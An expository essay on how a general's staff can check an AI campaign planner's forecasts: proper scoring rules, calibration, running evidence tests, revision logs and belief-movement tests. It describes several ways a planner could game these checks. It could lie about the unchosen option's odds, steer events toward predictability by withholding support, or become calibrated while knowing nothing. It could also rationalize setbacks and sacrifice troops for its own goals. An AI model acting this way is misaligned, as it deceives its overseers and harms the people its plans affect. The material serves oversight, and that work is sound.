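A commitment to stop works only if the plan has safe places to stop. A system could design a plan in which, every time the general looks, stopping would be worse than taking one more step. The general can ask on day 1 where the safe stopping places are and count a lack of them against the plan. But some good plans lack them too. Once Grant had left his supply lines behind on the way to Vicksburg, halting deep in enemy country might well have been worse than marching on.

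## Scoring forecasts of intermediate outcomes

In the sample commitment for the port, the system gave a 95% chance that the brigade would give up the far bank between day 4 and day 6. If the brigade had still held the bank on day 7, the system could have said this was the other 5%. One outcome can't refute a probability unless the forecast was 0% or 100%. A series of forecasts is harder to explain away, because events given a 95% chance should fail to happen only about one time in twenty.

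To check this, the staff have to use *intermediate outcomes*, which are observable events between the start of a plan and its final result. Once the port has fallen or held out, the general has nothing left to decide. The staff therefore ask the planner for the probability of each of a series of milestones, such as capturing the road junction by day 10.

### Two scores that reward honesty

The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the system gives the junction an 80% chance of falling by day 10, the forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the junction falls by then and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and the staff average them over many forecasts.

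The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Scores closer to zero are better. A forecast that gives the junction an 80% chance of falling scores −0.22 if it falls and −1.61 if it doesn't.

Suppose the planner believes that the chance is q but reports p. Its expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the report. The term (p − q)² is zero if the planner reports what it believes and positive otherwise, so an honest report gives the best expected score. Statisticians call a rule with this property a *strictly proper scoring rule*. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023).

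Some other rules that look fair don't reward honest forecasts. If the staff used the plain gap instead of the squared gap, a planner who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for saying 100%, and so would do best to claim certainty.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how they treat false certainty. If an event that the planner called impossible happens, the Brier score is 1, the worst possible, but the logarithmic score is minus infinity. Some harshness makes sense, since a general might leave a flank unguarded after hearing that an attack on it is impossible. But no later success can make up for a score of minus infinity, so a staff using the logarithmic score could refuse forecasts below 1% or above 99%.

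### Calibration and telling cases apart

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a planner is perfectly calibrated, for example, 80% of the events given an 80% chance happen. Such a planner can still give the general no useful information. Suppose three planners forecast the same 20 milestones, and the army reaches ten of them.

| Planner | Forecasts | Milestones reached | Average Brier score |
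|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% for all 20 | 10 of 20 | 0.25 |
| B | 90% for ten, 10% for the rest | 9 of the first ten, 1 of the rest | 0.09 |
| C | 60% for the same ten, 40% for the rest | 9 of the first ten, 1 of the rest | 0.18 |

Planners A and B are both calibrated, but only B's forecasts help anyone decide where to send a brigade, because A's don't separate likely milestones from unlikely ones. Planner C is badly calibrated but separates them exactly as well as B does, so a staff that noticed this could read C's 60% as 90% from then on. No similar correction would make A's forecasts useful.

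The Brier score combines the two qualities by adding the miscalibration to the uncertainty in the events themselves, then subtracting a term for how well the forecasts tell cases apart. For planner C this is 0.09 + 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.18. The staff should look at the parts separately, because they can correct miscalibration with arithmetic, while a planner that can't tell cases apart needs better information or judgment.

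People differ a lot in this second ability. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which Barbara Mellers and colleagues examined *superforecasters*, the people with the best records at predicting world events. Superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

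### A planner that always answers 50%

A planner that answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the enemy does. A vendor worried about its contract might find this attractive because the planner can never get a disastrous score. *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites a 2023 test by Schoenegger and Park in which GPT-4 did not significantly outperform this strategy on questions from a live forecasting tournament.

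The staff also need to write down their own forecasts as a baseline, because milestones differ in difficulty and beating 0.25 may only mean that the milestones were easy. A planner who averages 0.12 on ten milestones has done worse than staff who average 0.08 on the same ten. The baseline also removes the benefit of padding the list with easy milestones, such as the daily arrival of the mail truck, since the staff would score well on those too.

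The planner must not see the staff's baseline forecasts before it gives its own. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined ForecastBench in August 2026. This public test of AI forecasting shows many entrants the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on events. Among forecasters with enough finished questions to judge, 442 had scored worse than they would have by copying the price. None had clearly beaten it after accounting for the number of forecasters tested. A planner that sees the staff's forecasts can likewise copy them and appear exactly as skilled as the staff.

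### A test the general can check after every event

Averages are awkward in the middle of a campaign, because the general wants to know on day 6 whether the record is already bad enough to act on. A running test can answer that. Suppose the planner gives each milestone an 80% chance, and a sceptic on the staff gives each one 50%. The evidence against the planner starts at 1. After each milestone, the staff multiply it by the probability the sceptic gave to what happened, divided by the probability the planner gave to it:

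- After a miss, 0.50 / 0.20 = 2.5
- After a hit, 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625

Four straight misses bring the evidence to 2.5⁴, or about 39. If the army misses two milestones, reaches one and then misses two more, the evidence after each milestone is 2.5, 6.3, 3.9, 9.8 and 24.4. The staff agree beforehand to reject the planner's probabilities if the evidence ever reaches 20. This limits the risk of rejecting correct probabilities to 1/20, or 5%.

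That limit comes from *Ville's inequality*, which the French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939. The easiest way to see why it holds is to imagine the sceptic starting with one dollar and betting all of it on each milestone at the planner's odds. If the planner's 80% is correct, the sceptic's money grows on average by a factor of

0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1

so the bets are fair, and no rule about when to stop can turn fair bets into an expected profit. Now suppose the sceptic had a 10% chance of reaching $20 at some point. By quitting on reaching it, the sceptic would have an expected $2 from that possibility alone, having started with $1. Since that can't happen in a fair game, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%.

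The word "ever" makes the test useful to a headquarters, because it means the general can check the results after every event. With an ordinary statistical test, an officer who checked every night and stopped at the first bad result would raise false alarms far more than 5% of the time. The sceptic can also change the 50% between milestones, as long as each new number is written down before the outcome is known.

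The running total and the logarithmic score measure the same thing, because the logarithm of the total is the difference between the sceptic's summed log score and the planner's. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes tests of this kind as likelihood tests, which reject a theory when some alternative fits the events far better.

The test is slow to catch a planner that is only mildly overconfident. If the army reaches only half its milestones, the evidence takes about 15 milestones on average to reach 20. If the army reaches 70%, the planner's 80% is still too high, but the evidence tends to shrink, because two hits roughly cancel one miss. A sceptic who forecast 70% would eventually catch this planner, but that would typically take more than a hundred milestones. A total below 20 therefore doesn't show that the planner's forecasts are sound. If the total rises above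 20, the general should stop relying on the planner's numbers, including the ones it uses to justify the next crossing, though a plan can be good even when its forecasts are overconfident.

### What goes wrong in a war

A thirty-day campaign may have only ten milestones worth forecasting. In spring 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of AI systems, and even 99 questions were too few to tell which team was better. The staff can get more data by asking for small forecasts every day, such as how much ammunition will reach the near bank by nightfall. They should score each kind of forecast separately, because a planner may be very good at predicting ammunition deliveries but very bad at predicting what the enemy commander will do.

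Milestones in one campaign also depend on each other. Suppose four of them all need the ferries, the ferries have a 20% chance of breaking down, and nothing else can go wrong. Then 80% is the correct forecast for each milestone on day 1. But if the ferries break down, the army misses all four and the evidence reaches 39, so the test raises a false alarm 20% of the time instead of 5%. Asking for a new forecast just before each milestone, based on everything that has happened so far, fixes this. Once the ferries have failed, an honest planner would lower the other three forecasts to 1% or so, and the evidence would fall to about 0.3.

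The same problem makes it hard to judge forecasters on a subject where outcomes are correlated. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts think these errors should count as one big mistake instead of dozens of small ones.

People will also dispute what happened, mostly when the outcome was bad. Even if the staff agreed beforehand on what counts as capturing the junction, the drone pictures may not show whether the column captured it. One solution is to make the milestone require a judge's confirmation, as in "By midnight on day 10, the judge confirms that the southern column holds the junction." The planner then has to allow for smoke and confusion in its forecast, and an unclear result counts as a miss.

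Forecasts about options the general doesn't choose are harder to score. On day 5 the system may forecast an 80% chance that the junction falls if a second brigade crosses and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The general can try only one of these, and ordinary scores check only the forecast for the option taken. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, distinguish accuracy about the options someone might actually take from accuracy about those that the forecast itself has ruled out.

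A planner can exploit this. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example by Othman and Sandholm that fits the junction. Suppose the column has a 50% chance of taking the junction by the coast road and a 25% chance by the hill road. If the planner reports both chances honestly, the general picks the coast road and the planner's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If the planner falsely gives the coast road 20%, the general picks the hill road, and the planner's honest 25% forecast for that road has an expected score of −0.56. The lie improves the planner's expected score but halves the army's chance of taking the junction. Nobody will discover it, because the column doesn't take the coast road.

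Chen and colleagues showed that a decision-maker can prevent this by choosing partly at random, so that every option has some chance of being tried. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to picking a bad option, and a general who chose at random how to use a brigade would soon be removed. But a staff could randomize small choices, such as which of two similar roads a supply convoy takes. Computer games allow a better test than randomizing. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, are using the strategy game Freeciv, where they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what would have happened.

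Finally, people react to forecasts. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a government that imposes social distancing because Covid cases are forecast to rise, and so prevents the rise. If the government acts whenever the forecast is above 50% and its action always works, no forecast can be right. Sealing forecasts keeps the enemy from reacting to them, but the general will still react. If the planner tells him that an enemy attack on day 12 is 80% likely, he may send reinforcements that deter it, and the planner then gets a terrible score for a useful warning. Boeken and colleagues recommend a separate forecast for each response, so the planner would give one probability of an attack if the general reinforces and another if he doesn't. This accounts for the general's reaction, but nobody can check the forecast for the option he doesn't choose.

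### How to be calibrated while knowing nothing

In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster with no knowledge can become calibrated over time, whatever happens. One method is to forecast only in steps of 10% and record how often the events given each forecast happen. Suppose events given 30% have happened too often, while those given 40% have happened too rarely. For the next event the forecaster picks 30% or 40% at random, with the odds chosen so that neither outcome can make its record much worse. It can always find such a pair of neighboring steps, or a single step whose record is already perfect, because events given 0% can't happen too rarely and events given 100% can't happen too often. Even an enemy who knew the method couldn't spoil the forecaster's calibration without predicting its random choices.

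Later work extended this from calibration to a very wide class of tests. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) explain in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* that if a real expert is likely to pass a test, someone who knows nothing but plans carefully can often be just as likely to pass it. Penalties don't prevent this. Olszewski and Sandroni describe a contract that pays an expert for a theory and imposes a fine larger than the payment if the theory fails, but an ignorant expert who is sure of passing will sign it too.

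The running test has a crude form of this weakness. A planner that forecasts 50% whenever the sceptic does will keep the evidence at 1 for the whole war.

Olszewski and Sandroni built a test that a cheat can't be sure of passing. The forecaster must hand over a complete theory at the start, with a forecast for what follows every possible sequence of events, whereas ordinary tests use only the forecasts for the sequence that occurs. A campaign planner would have to assign a probability to every branch of the plan and seal them all in advance. The test is more a mathematical result than a practical tool. They point out that if the tester has any finite list of ways the world might work, a cheat can still prepare a random theory that will almost certainly pass under all of them.

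Comparing two forecasters seems more promising. Feinberg and Stewart proposed *cross-calibration*, which groups events by what both forecasters said. The staff would take all the milestones to which the planner gave 80% and a rival gave 50%, and count how many the army reached. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) reports that someone who knows the true probabilities always passes, whatever the others do, and that an ignorant forecaster tested alongside such a person can pass only in a mathematically small set of worlds. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) describes a similar result for an informed and an uninformed forecaster, in which either the test identifies the informed one or the other's forecasts were close to the truth.

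Someone certifying a planner on thousands of exercises should worry about these theorems more than the general at the river should. Foster and Vohra's method needs a long series of forecasts, and it produces calibration without any ability to tell cases apart. Officers who know something about the enemy should outperform it if they keep their forecasts hidden.

### When the planner can make its forecasts come true

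The proof that honest forecasts get the best expected score assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. If an event has probability q, an honest forecaster's expected Brier score is q(1 − q), where lower is better. This is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance and about 0.01 for one with a 99% chance, so a planner that can change q can improve its score by making events more predictable. As Hudson says of the general danger, "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one." The scoring rule therefore gives the planner a reason to withhold artillery from a brigade whose fight could otherwise go either way, because that makes the brigade's defeat easier to predict.

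Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers who see the forecast decide whether to withdraw their money. Under their formula, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published. An AI that only minimizes its expected Brier score would publish none of them. It would instead forecast that a run is certain, which makes the real chance about 95% and gives an expected score of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an accurate forecast of 10% or 90%. This exaggerated forecast also helps to ruin a bank that an accurate forecast of 10% would probably have saved.

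Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate when forecasts influence events. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. These were toy models in which the forecaster could influence events only by publishing a number. The planner at the port can also influence them by commanding an army.

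They also looked for scoring rules that avoid the problem. For yes-or-no questions, a rule can keep the error arbitrarily small if the forecaster's influence is limited, but only if it penalizes the same mistake enormously more at some probabilities than at others. No proper rule can do this when there are three or more possible outcomes.

Hudson's remedy is to have two forecasters compete and score each by how far it beats the other. Making the world more predictable helps both equally, so neither gains an advantage. In a small simulated environment, training this way removed manipulation that a model had already learned. The main proofs assume that both forecasters know the true probabilities, but two planners with the same blind spot wouldn't know them. At the port, a planner that issues the orders knows them in advance, so it could beat its rival by giving orders the rival wouldn't expect.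 The competition works better between two forecasters who give no orders.

Another approach is to reward the planner for the result itself, such as capturing a port with few casualties. Hudson notes that this requires someone to state exactly what the army wants, including how many casualties it would accept to capture the port. Boeken and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, adding a suitably scaled proper score to such a reward makes honest forecasting the best policy as well. The safest arrangement for the general is probably to use forecast scores to judge the planner but not to train it. However, an army that renews its contract with whichever vendor has the best Brier score is still selecting for predictable wars, even if nobody intends it. A planner could also forecast every milestone accurately while pursuing goals of its own.

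### How well AI systems forecast in late 2026

On ordinary questions about world events, the best AI systems are now about as good as the best human forecasters. In October 2025, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best language model on ForecastBench, against 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that models would catch up in late 2026. By July 2026, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system came from the company Cassi AI.

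Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast* (2026). It objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. It also says the AI systems may be relying on market prices. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. These are fair points, and the Forecasting Research Institute admits that the age of the human forecasts is a weakness. But Dominus found that the superforecasters hadn't clearly beaten the market price either.

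Metaculus has fresher human forecasts, because its professionals and the AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. It also hides the professionals' answers so that nobody can copy them. A score of zero would mean that the two teams did equally well:

| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
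| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals' lead in the summer was far too small to be significant, though four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system. In September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The contest is open to anyone, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The developer of the winning system had spent less than 150 hours on it.

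These records are limited evidence of how well a campaign planner would forecast. The questions have clear answers within a few months, the forecasters don't control the events, and nobody is trying to make them wrong. The planner's most important forecasts are conditional, such as what happens if a second brigade crosses. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts it consulted thought in November that AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

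These systems may be more immediately useful for checking the planner. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company needs ten minutes and charges a few dollars. At that price a headquarters could get an outside forecast for every milestone every night, and use it as the baseline or the sceptic's forecast in the running test. It would have to run the forecaster on its own secure computers, since the facts that matter at the river aren't in the news. It should probably combine several good systems. In the Metaculus spring contest the best single AI system scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten did better, at around −2, though adding dozens of weaker systems made the results worse.

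## Telling replanning from rationalization

When the nightly forecasts change, the planner's orders should often change too. A system that kept to its day-1 orders for thirty days whatever the enemy did would be a bad planner, so the general can't treat every departure from the plan as a failure. *Replanning* means changing the remaining actions because of new information, while *rationalization* means changing the account of what the plan expected so that it fits what happened. A system can do both at once. After the bridgehead falls, it might sensibly send the southern column by another road and falsely claim that this was always the plan.

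### Fixed plans and policies

A fixed plan is an ordered list of actions, such as crossing on day 2, digging in on day 3 and advancing on day 4. A *policy* gives an action for each situation the planner might observe, such as "advance if the enemy has left the ridge, and otherwise dig in". An army may follow the same policy in two campaigns and do quite different things in each.

When a plan is a policy that assigns an order to every possible situation, it is easy to say afterward that the plan always allowed for what happened. Suppose that on each of three mornings the staff observe whether the enemy has attacked, and the system then orders the brigade to advance or to hold. There are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible situations, so there are 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible policies. The campaign passes through only three of those situations, and whatever three orders the system gives, 2,048 of the policies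 would have produced them. If nobody recorded the policy, claiming that the orders followed a policy therefore rules out nothing. If the system recorded a single policy on day 1, three orders chosen at random would match it only one time in eight.

The army can record a policy without being able to read it, by freezing a copy of the planning software on day 1 along with any random numbers it uses. On day 5 the staff can give the copy all the reports received so far and see whether it orders the second crossing. If it does, the order followed from the policy. This doesn't show that the system meant to lose the bridgehead, because the second crossing may have been only a fallback in case the bridgehead was lost.

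Some situations are outside the policy. Fritz and McIlraith, in *Monitoring Policy Execution*, point out that planners often ignore unlikely outcomes to save time, or use a model that wrongly leaves them out. When an unforeseen situation arises, their program starts from one that was planned for, recalculates whatever the difference affects, and checks whether another action is now better. A planner that does this should tell the general that the policy had no answer ready, because nobody could have examined the new order on day 1.

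### The conditions each step needs

Researchers in AI planning have worked on a simpler version of this problem since they first had robots push boxes between rooms. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes PLANEX, a program that supervised such a robot. PLANEX used a *triangle table*, which lists the facts that each action needs and shows whether they were true at the start or come from an earlier action. With this table, it could work out which facts had to be true already, at any point in the plan, for the rest of the plan to succeed. The paper calls each such set of facts a *kernel*.

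After every action, PLANEX started from the goal and worked backwards until it found a kernel that was true, then carried out the action that came next. It could therefore repeat a step that had failed, or skip one that had become unnecessary. If no kernel was true, it called for a new plan.

For the southern column's attack on the road junction, the kernels might look like this:

| Next step | What must already be true |
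|---|---|
| Repair the road | Engineers are in place; the guns have fuel; the column is at full strength; at most one enemy battalion holds the junction |
| Bring up the guns | The road is open; the guns have fuel; the column is at full strength; at most one enemy battalion holds the junction |
| Attack | The guns are in range; the column is at full strength; at most one enemy battalion holds the junction |
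| None | The column holds the junction |

If a second enemy battalion reaches the junction while the engineers are still repairing the road, the repair can go on, but the condition for the attack has failed, and the staff know this days before the attack would begin.

A table recorded on day 1 would also help with the argument about the bridgehead. If the table lists the far bank as a condition for something the army must do on day 8, it would contradict any claim from the system on day 5 that the plan no longer needed the far bank. If no later step depends on the far bank, the plan can continue without it, though losing it may still have been a blunder.

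*Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) lists two questions people ask during a plan's execution: why do I need to replan now, and why do I *not* need to? A planner with stored conditions can answer the first by naming the condition that failed, and the second by showing that the surprise didn't affect any of them. The general should ask the second question on day 5, and shouldn't accept a story about the enemy's reserves unless the system can also show which conditions still hold.

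An opaque planner may not use conditions to plan, and would then have to produce the table separately. The staff can test such a table in simulation by removing one fact at a time. If the simulated attack fails when they remove a fact the table doesn't list, the table is incomplete.

### Whether the plan is still the best one

A plan can still work after it has stopped being the best choice. Fritz and McIlraith (2007), in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, store with each step the alternatives the planner rejected, what each was worth, and which facts those values depended on. When something unexpected happens, their program recalculates only the values that the event affects. In their example, a shopper has chosen the nearer of two markets although its prices are higher. If the shopper has to buy more than expected, the farther market may become the better choice. A price change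 at a third market that the planner never considered makes no difference.

They tested the method on 2,574 small disruptions to shopping plans of this kind. It confirmed that the original plan was still the best in 1,785 cases and found that the plan no longer worked in 105. The other 684 cases triggered replanning, which showed that the original plan was still the best in 340 of them. The original plan therefore remained the best after about 83% of the disruptions. On average, the check was about 200 times faster than planning again from scratch.

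These disruptions each changed a single fact or number, and no enemy chose them. Still, a system's claim that a setback doesn't change the plan may well be correct. The general can check it against the stored alternatives. Suppose the system recorded on day 1 that its plan had a 72% chance of taking the port, compared with 66% for a plan that kept the whole army in the south. If losing the bridging equipment lowers the first figure to 60% and doesn't change the second, continuing requires a good reason, such as the difficulty of switching.

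### Repairing a plan or starting again

In *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, Tewari (2026) models the choice between fixing the damaged part of a plan and writing a new one. Under the paper's assumptions, the best policy is to repair the plan if the damage is below a certain depth, and otherwise to replace it or give up the goal. The depth depends on how many later actions relied on what broke. If one random action fails in a ten-step plan where each step depends on the one before, an average of 5.5 actions need rechecking, including the one that failed. If the plan consists of two independent chains of five steps, the average is 3.

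Other people also rely on the plan. Tewari cites a 2006 experiment in which repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions and full replanning changed 66.0%. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) likewise found that repairing disrupted travel plans took fewer edits than replanning them. Each change would make more work for a southern column that has already moved its fuel and guns to suit the old plan.

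Tewari's work is mathematical, and his computer checks test the algebra, not real agents. But his model supports the system's defenders on one point, by showing that when switching plans carries a penalty, it can be rational to continue with a damaged plan that nobody would now choose from scratch. Persistence after a setback is therefore not in itself a sign of rationalization. A planner persisting for this reason should be able to say that the plan has become worse and that switching would be worse than continuing.

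### What agents built on language models do

Current AI agents often fail to act on evidence that should make them change course. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by systems of several language-model agents working together. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

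In one example, set in a simulated software company, an agent had to get information from a colleague named Alex Turner. It changed the name of the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply.

The 72% figure calls for caution because a language model did the annotating and the study included only failed runs. Successful runs may also contain plenty of contrary evidence. Two of the remedies that the study found would apply to the most failures also suit a military campaign: setting the criteria for success at the start, and having an independent judge read the evidence that the agents ignored.

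Agents also depart from plans for no good reason. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three language models write plans, then gave each plan to an ordinary step-by-step agent running on the model that wrote it. On three of four sets of tasks, the agents carried out the declared steps in order in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the task. They did worse with longer plans. In simulated homes, one model followed none of its plans of eight or more steps.

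Some of these departures may have been sensible. But when the researchers used software that enforced the structure of the plan, the success rate rose from 48% to 92% in the simulated homes, though only from 36% to 44% on programming tasks. If a planner built this way departs from its day-1 plan, it may simply have lost track of the plan, without having a hidden purpose or new information.

### A revision log

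To separate these cases, the staff need a record of each change, written when the system makes it. An entry for the morning of day 6 might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What was observed | The enemy took the far bank on day 5; the army lost 350 soldiers and most of the bridging equipment |
| Which earlier forecast it contradicted | At most a quarter of the equipment lost by day 6 |
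| What changed | The system orders a second northern crossing, which it had ruled out until the junction fell |
| Chance of taking the port by day 30 | Was 72%, now 60% |
| Expected casualties for the whole campaign | Were 1,500, now 2,100 |

The general may still reject the second crossing, but this is replanning because the system identifies which forecast failed and lists the drawbacks of the change. A rationalizing system would leave the second and third fields empty and repeat the old numbers.

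The officers who check reports against the day-1 commitment should fill in the first two fields, and the planner can then add the rest. Each entry goes into the numbered register before anyone carries out the new order. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) similarly divides a software agent's long job into steps and independently audits its state after each one.

A system that adjusts its orders every few minutes can't write an entry each time. The staff might require one only when a change affects a commitment or moves the estimated chance of success by five points. They should measure that movement from the last entry. If they measured it from the previous estimate, the system could lower its estimate by four points every night without ever triggering an entry.

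The log should also have an entry for any day when a stored condition failed and nothing changed. Some people who delegate long tasks to AI seem to want something similar. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 16 professionals wrote instructions for an AI working on its own, and one told it to report daily on what it had learned and whether this had changed its thinking.

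### Signs of rationalization

After a week or two the log may show some of these patterns:

- The objective changes after the event. The army was supposed to take the port, but once the attack stalls the aim becomes to "fix the garrison in place".
- Deadlines only move back. The enemy's reserves were going to move north by day 9, then by day 15, then by day 20.
- The chance of success never falls, even after the army loses a brigade.
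- The system explains an order with information it didn't have at the time, such as justifying the crossing on day 2 with a radio message intercepted on day 4.
- No setback ever contradicts an earlier forecast.

Most of these can happen innocently. Governments do change their aims during wars, although someone in authority should then have signed the change. Deadlines in an honest plan slip too, but related dates usually move together. If the ferries turn out to be half as fast as expected, every date that depends on them should move back on the day the staff find out. It is more suspicious if the system moves each date separately, just as it arrives.

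A computer can look for some of these signs in the army's actions instead of its explanations. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (2019) describes a program that estimates whether each action an agent takes brings it closer to its declared goal. The method would help when the stated objective stays the same but the orders stop serving it. However, a real sacrifice would also look like a step away from the goal.

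A planner can honestly report a chance of success that never falls. If the main danger is a storm that could sink the supply ships, each calm day makes success slightly more likely, so the estimate may rise for weeks. To judge whether an estimate is too steady, the staff need to know how much an honest one should move.

### How much a forecast should move

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, found a way to test this without knowing what the right forecast was. They measure *movement* by squaring each change in the forecast and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability, so it is zero once the outcome is known. For a rational forecaster,

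expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty

If a forecast changes from p to p′, its movement minus the reduction in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − p′). For a rational forecaster, p − p′ averages zero by conservation of expected evidence, so the whole expression does too.

Suppose a planner gives a 90% chance of taking the port every day until the campaign ends. If the army takes it, the forecast jumps from 0.9 to 1 and the movement is 0.1² = 0.01. If the army fails, the forecast drops to 0 and the movement is 0.9² = 0.81. If 90% was the right forecast, the average is

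0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09

The average movement equals the initial uncertainty, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the planner passes the test. If the army takes the port only 60% of the time, the average movement is 0.33, more than three times what it should be.

A planner that never changes its estimate can therefore pass if the estimate is right on average, even if it ignores every setback. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that their test doesn't catch people who ignore a piece of evidence, which is a serious gap here. But the equation must also hold after any particular event that the forecaster knows about, so the staff can check whether it holds for the campaigns in which the bridgehead fell.

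Suppose the army takes the port in 70% of all campaigns, but in 44% when it loses the bridgehead and 82% when it keeps it. A planner that always forecasts 70% should have an average movement of 0.21, and over all the campaigns it does. But the average is 0.31 when the bridgehead is lost and 0.16 when it is kept. These two errors cancel out in the overall average, so they are visible only when the cases are measured separately.

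### One campaign and many

One campaign can expose a planner whose forecasts swing wildly. A forecast's total movement is the sum of its squared changes. Starting from 90%, a rational forecaster has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above 1.64, and a planner that switches between 90% and 50% eleven times reaches 1.76. But a planner that explains away its losses usually changes its forecasts too little, and one campaign can't show that it is irrational, because Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecast can also move very little in a single case. Their example is a politician who will lose an election only by making a gaffe. Each day without a gaffe raises the chance of winning slightly, and the squares of these small changes add up to almost nothing.

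Running many simulated campaigns can show whether a planner is replanning or rationalizing. Suppose the planner's estimate of success climbs steadily from 70% on day 1 to 95% on day 25. In one campaign, this may only mean that things went well. If it happens in all 200 simulated campaigns, the planner is not forecasting honestly, because the average estimate on day 25 should still be about 70%. For every three campaigns in which the estimate reached 95%, it should have fallen to near zero in about one other. This test assumes that setbacks are as common in the simulator as the planner expects.

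The test depends heavily on the number of campaigns. For 200 forecasts that each start at 50%, the total movement should average 50, and Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational forecaster's total will fall between 14.6 and 85.4 at least 95% of the time. For 20 such forecasts, the same method gives no lower limit. These bounds allow for the worst case. The ordinary version of the test is more sensitive, and Augenblick and Rabin recommend it once the total movement in the data is at least 3.

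They also tried the test on real forecasts. More than three thousand people who forecast world events showed about 20% more movement than they should have. A program that predicted baseball games showed slightly too little, and prices on a large betting market were about right. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. The staff at the river might therefore worry too much about each night's patrol reports and too little about losing a brigade's bridging equipment.

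Researchers have begun to run similar tests on language models. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures whether a model's confidence predictably moves further in the direction it already leaned, whatever the evidence. A model may give slightly different numbers each time someone asks the same question, and this noise adds movement unrelated to the evidence. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) corrects for this noise. A staff could estimate it by asking the planner for the same forecast several times before any new report arrives.

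The general can also compare the real campaign with the simulated ones. If the system's estimate usually fell by about 20 points when it lost a bridgehead in simulation, but stays at 90% on day 5, the general should ask what is different this time. The only good answer is that the system expected the loss. If it had already given the loss a 95% chance on day 1, its estimate should barely move.

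## A planner that uses the excuse to pursue other aims

A system that gave the loss of the bridgehead a 95% chance on day 1 has shown that it expected the loss, but it may still have arranged the loss for a purpose its commanders would never approve. *Goal divergence* is a difference between what a planner pursues and what its commanders want, and it doesn't require malice. A system trained on simulated campaigns might learn to put the protection of its own data links above almost everything else, because the campaigns went badly whenever the links failed. It would then sacrifice brigades to protect the links and call the losses part of the plan for the port.

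*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a research survey, counts a message as deceptive if it gives the receiver a belief that the sender doesn't share, the receiver acts sensibly on that belief, and the action benefits the sender. This definition can be applied without settling whether an AI system has intentions. The survey treats hallucination, in which a model makes something up and gains nothing by it, as a separate problem. If the system invents a purpose for losing the bridgehead and so gets a second brigade for its data links, it has deceived the general by this definition.

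### Two planners with the same story

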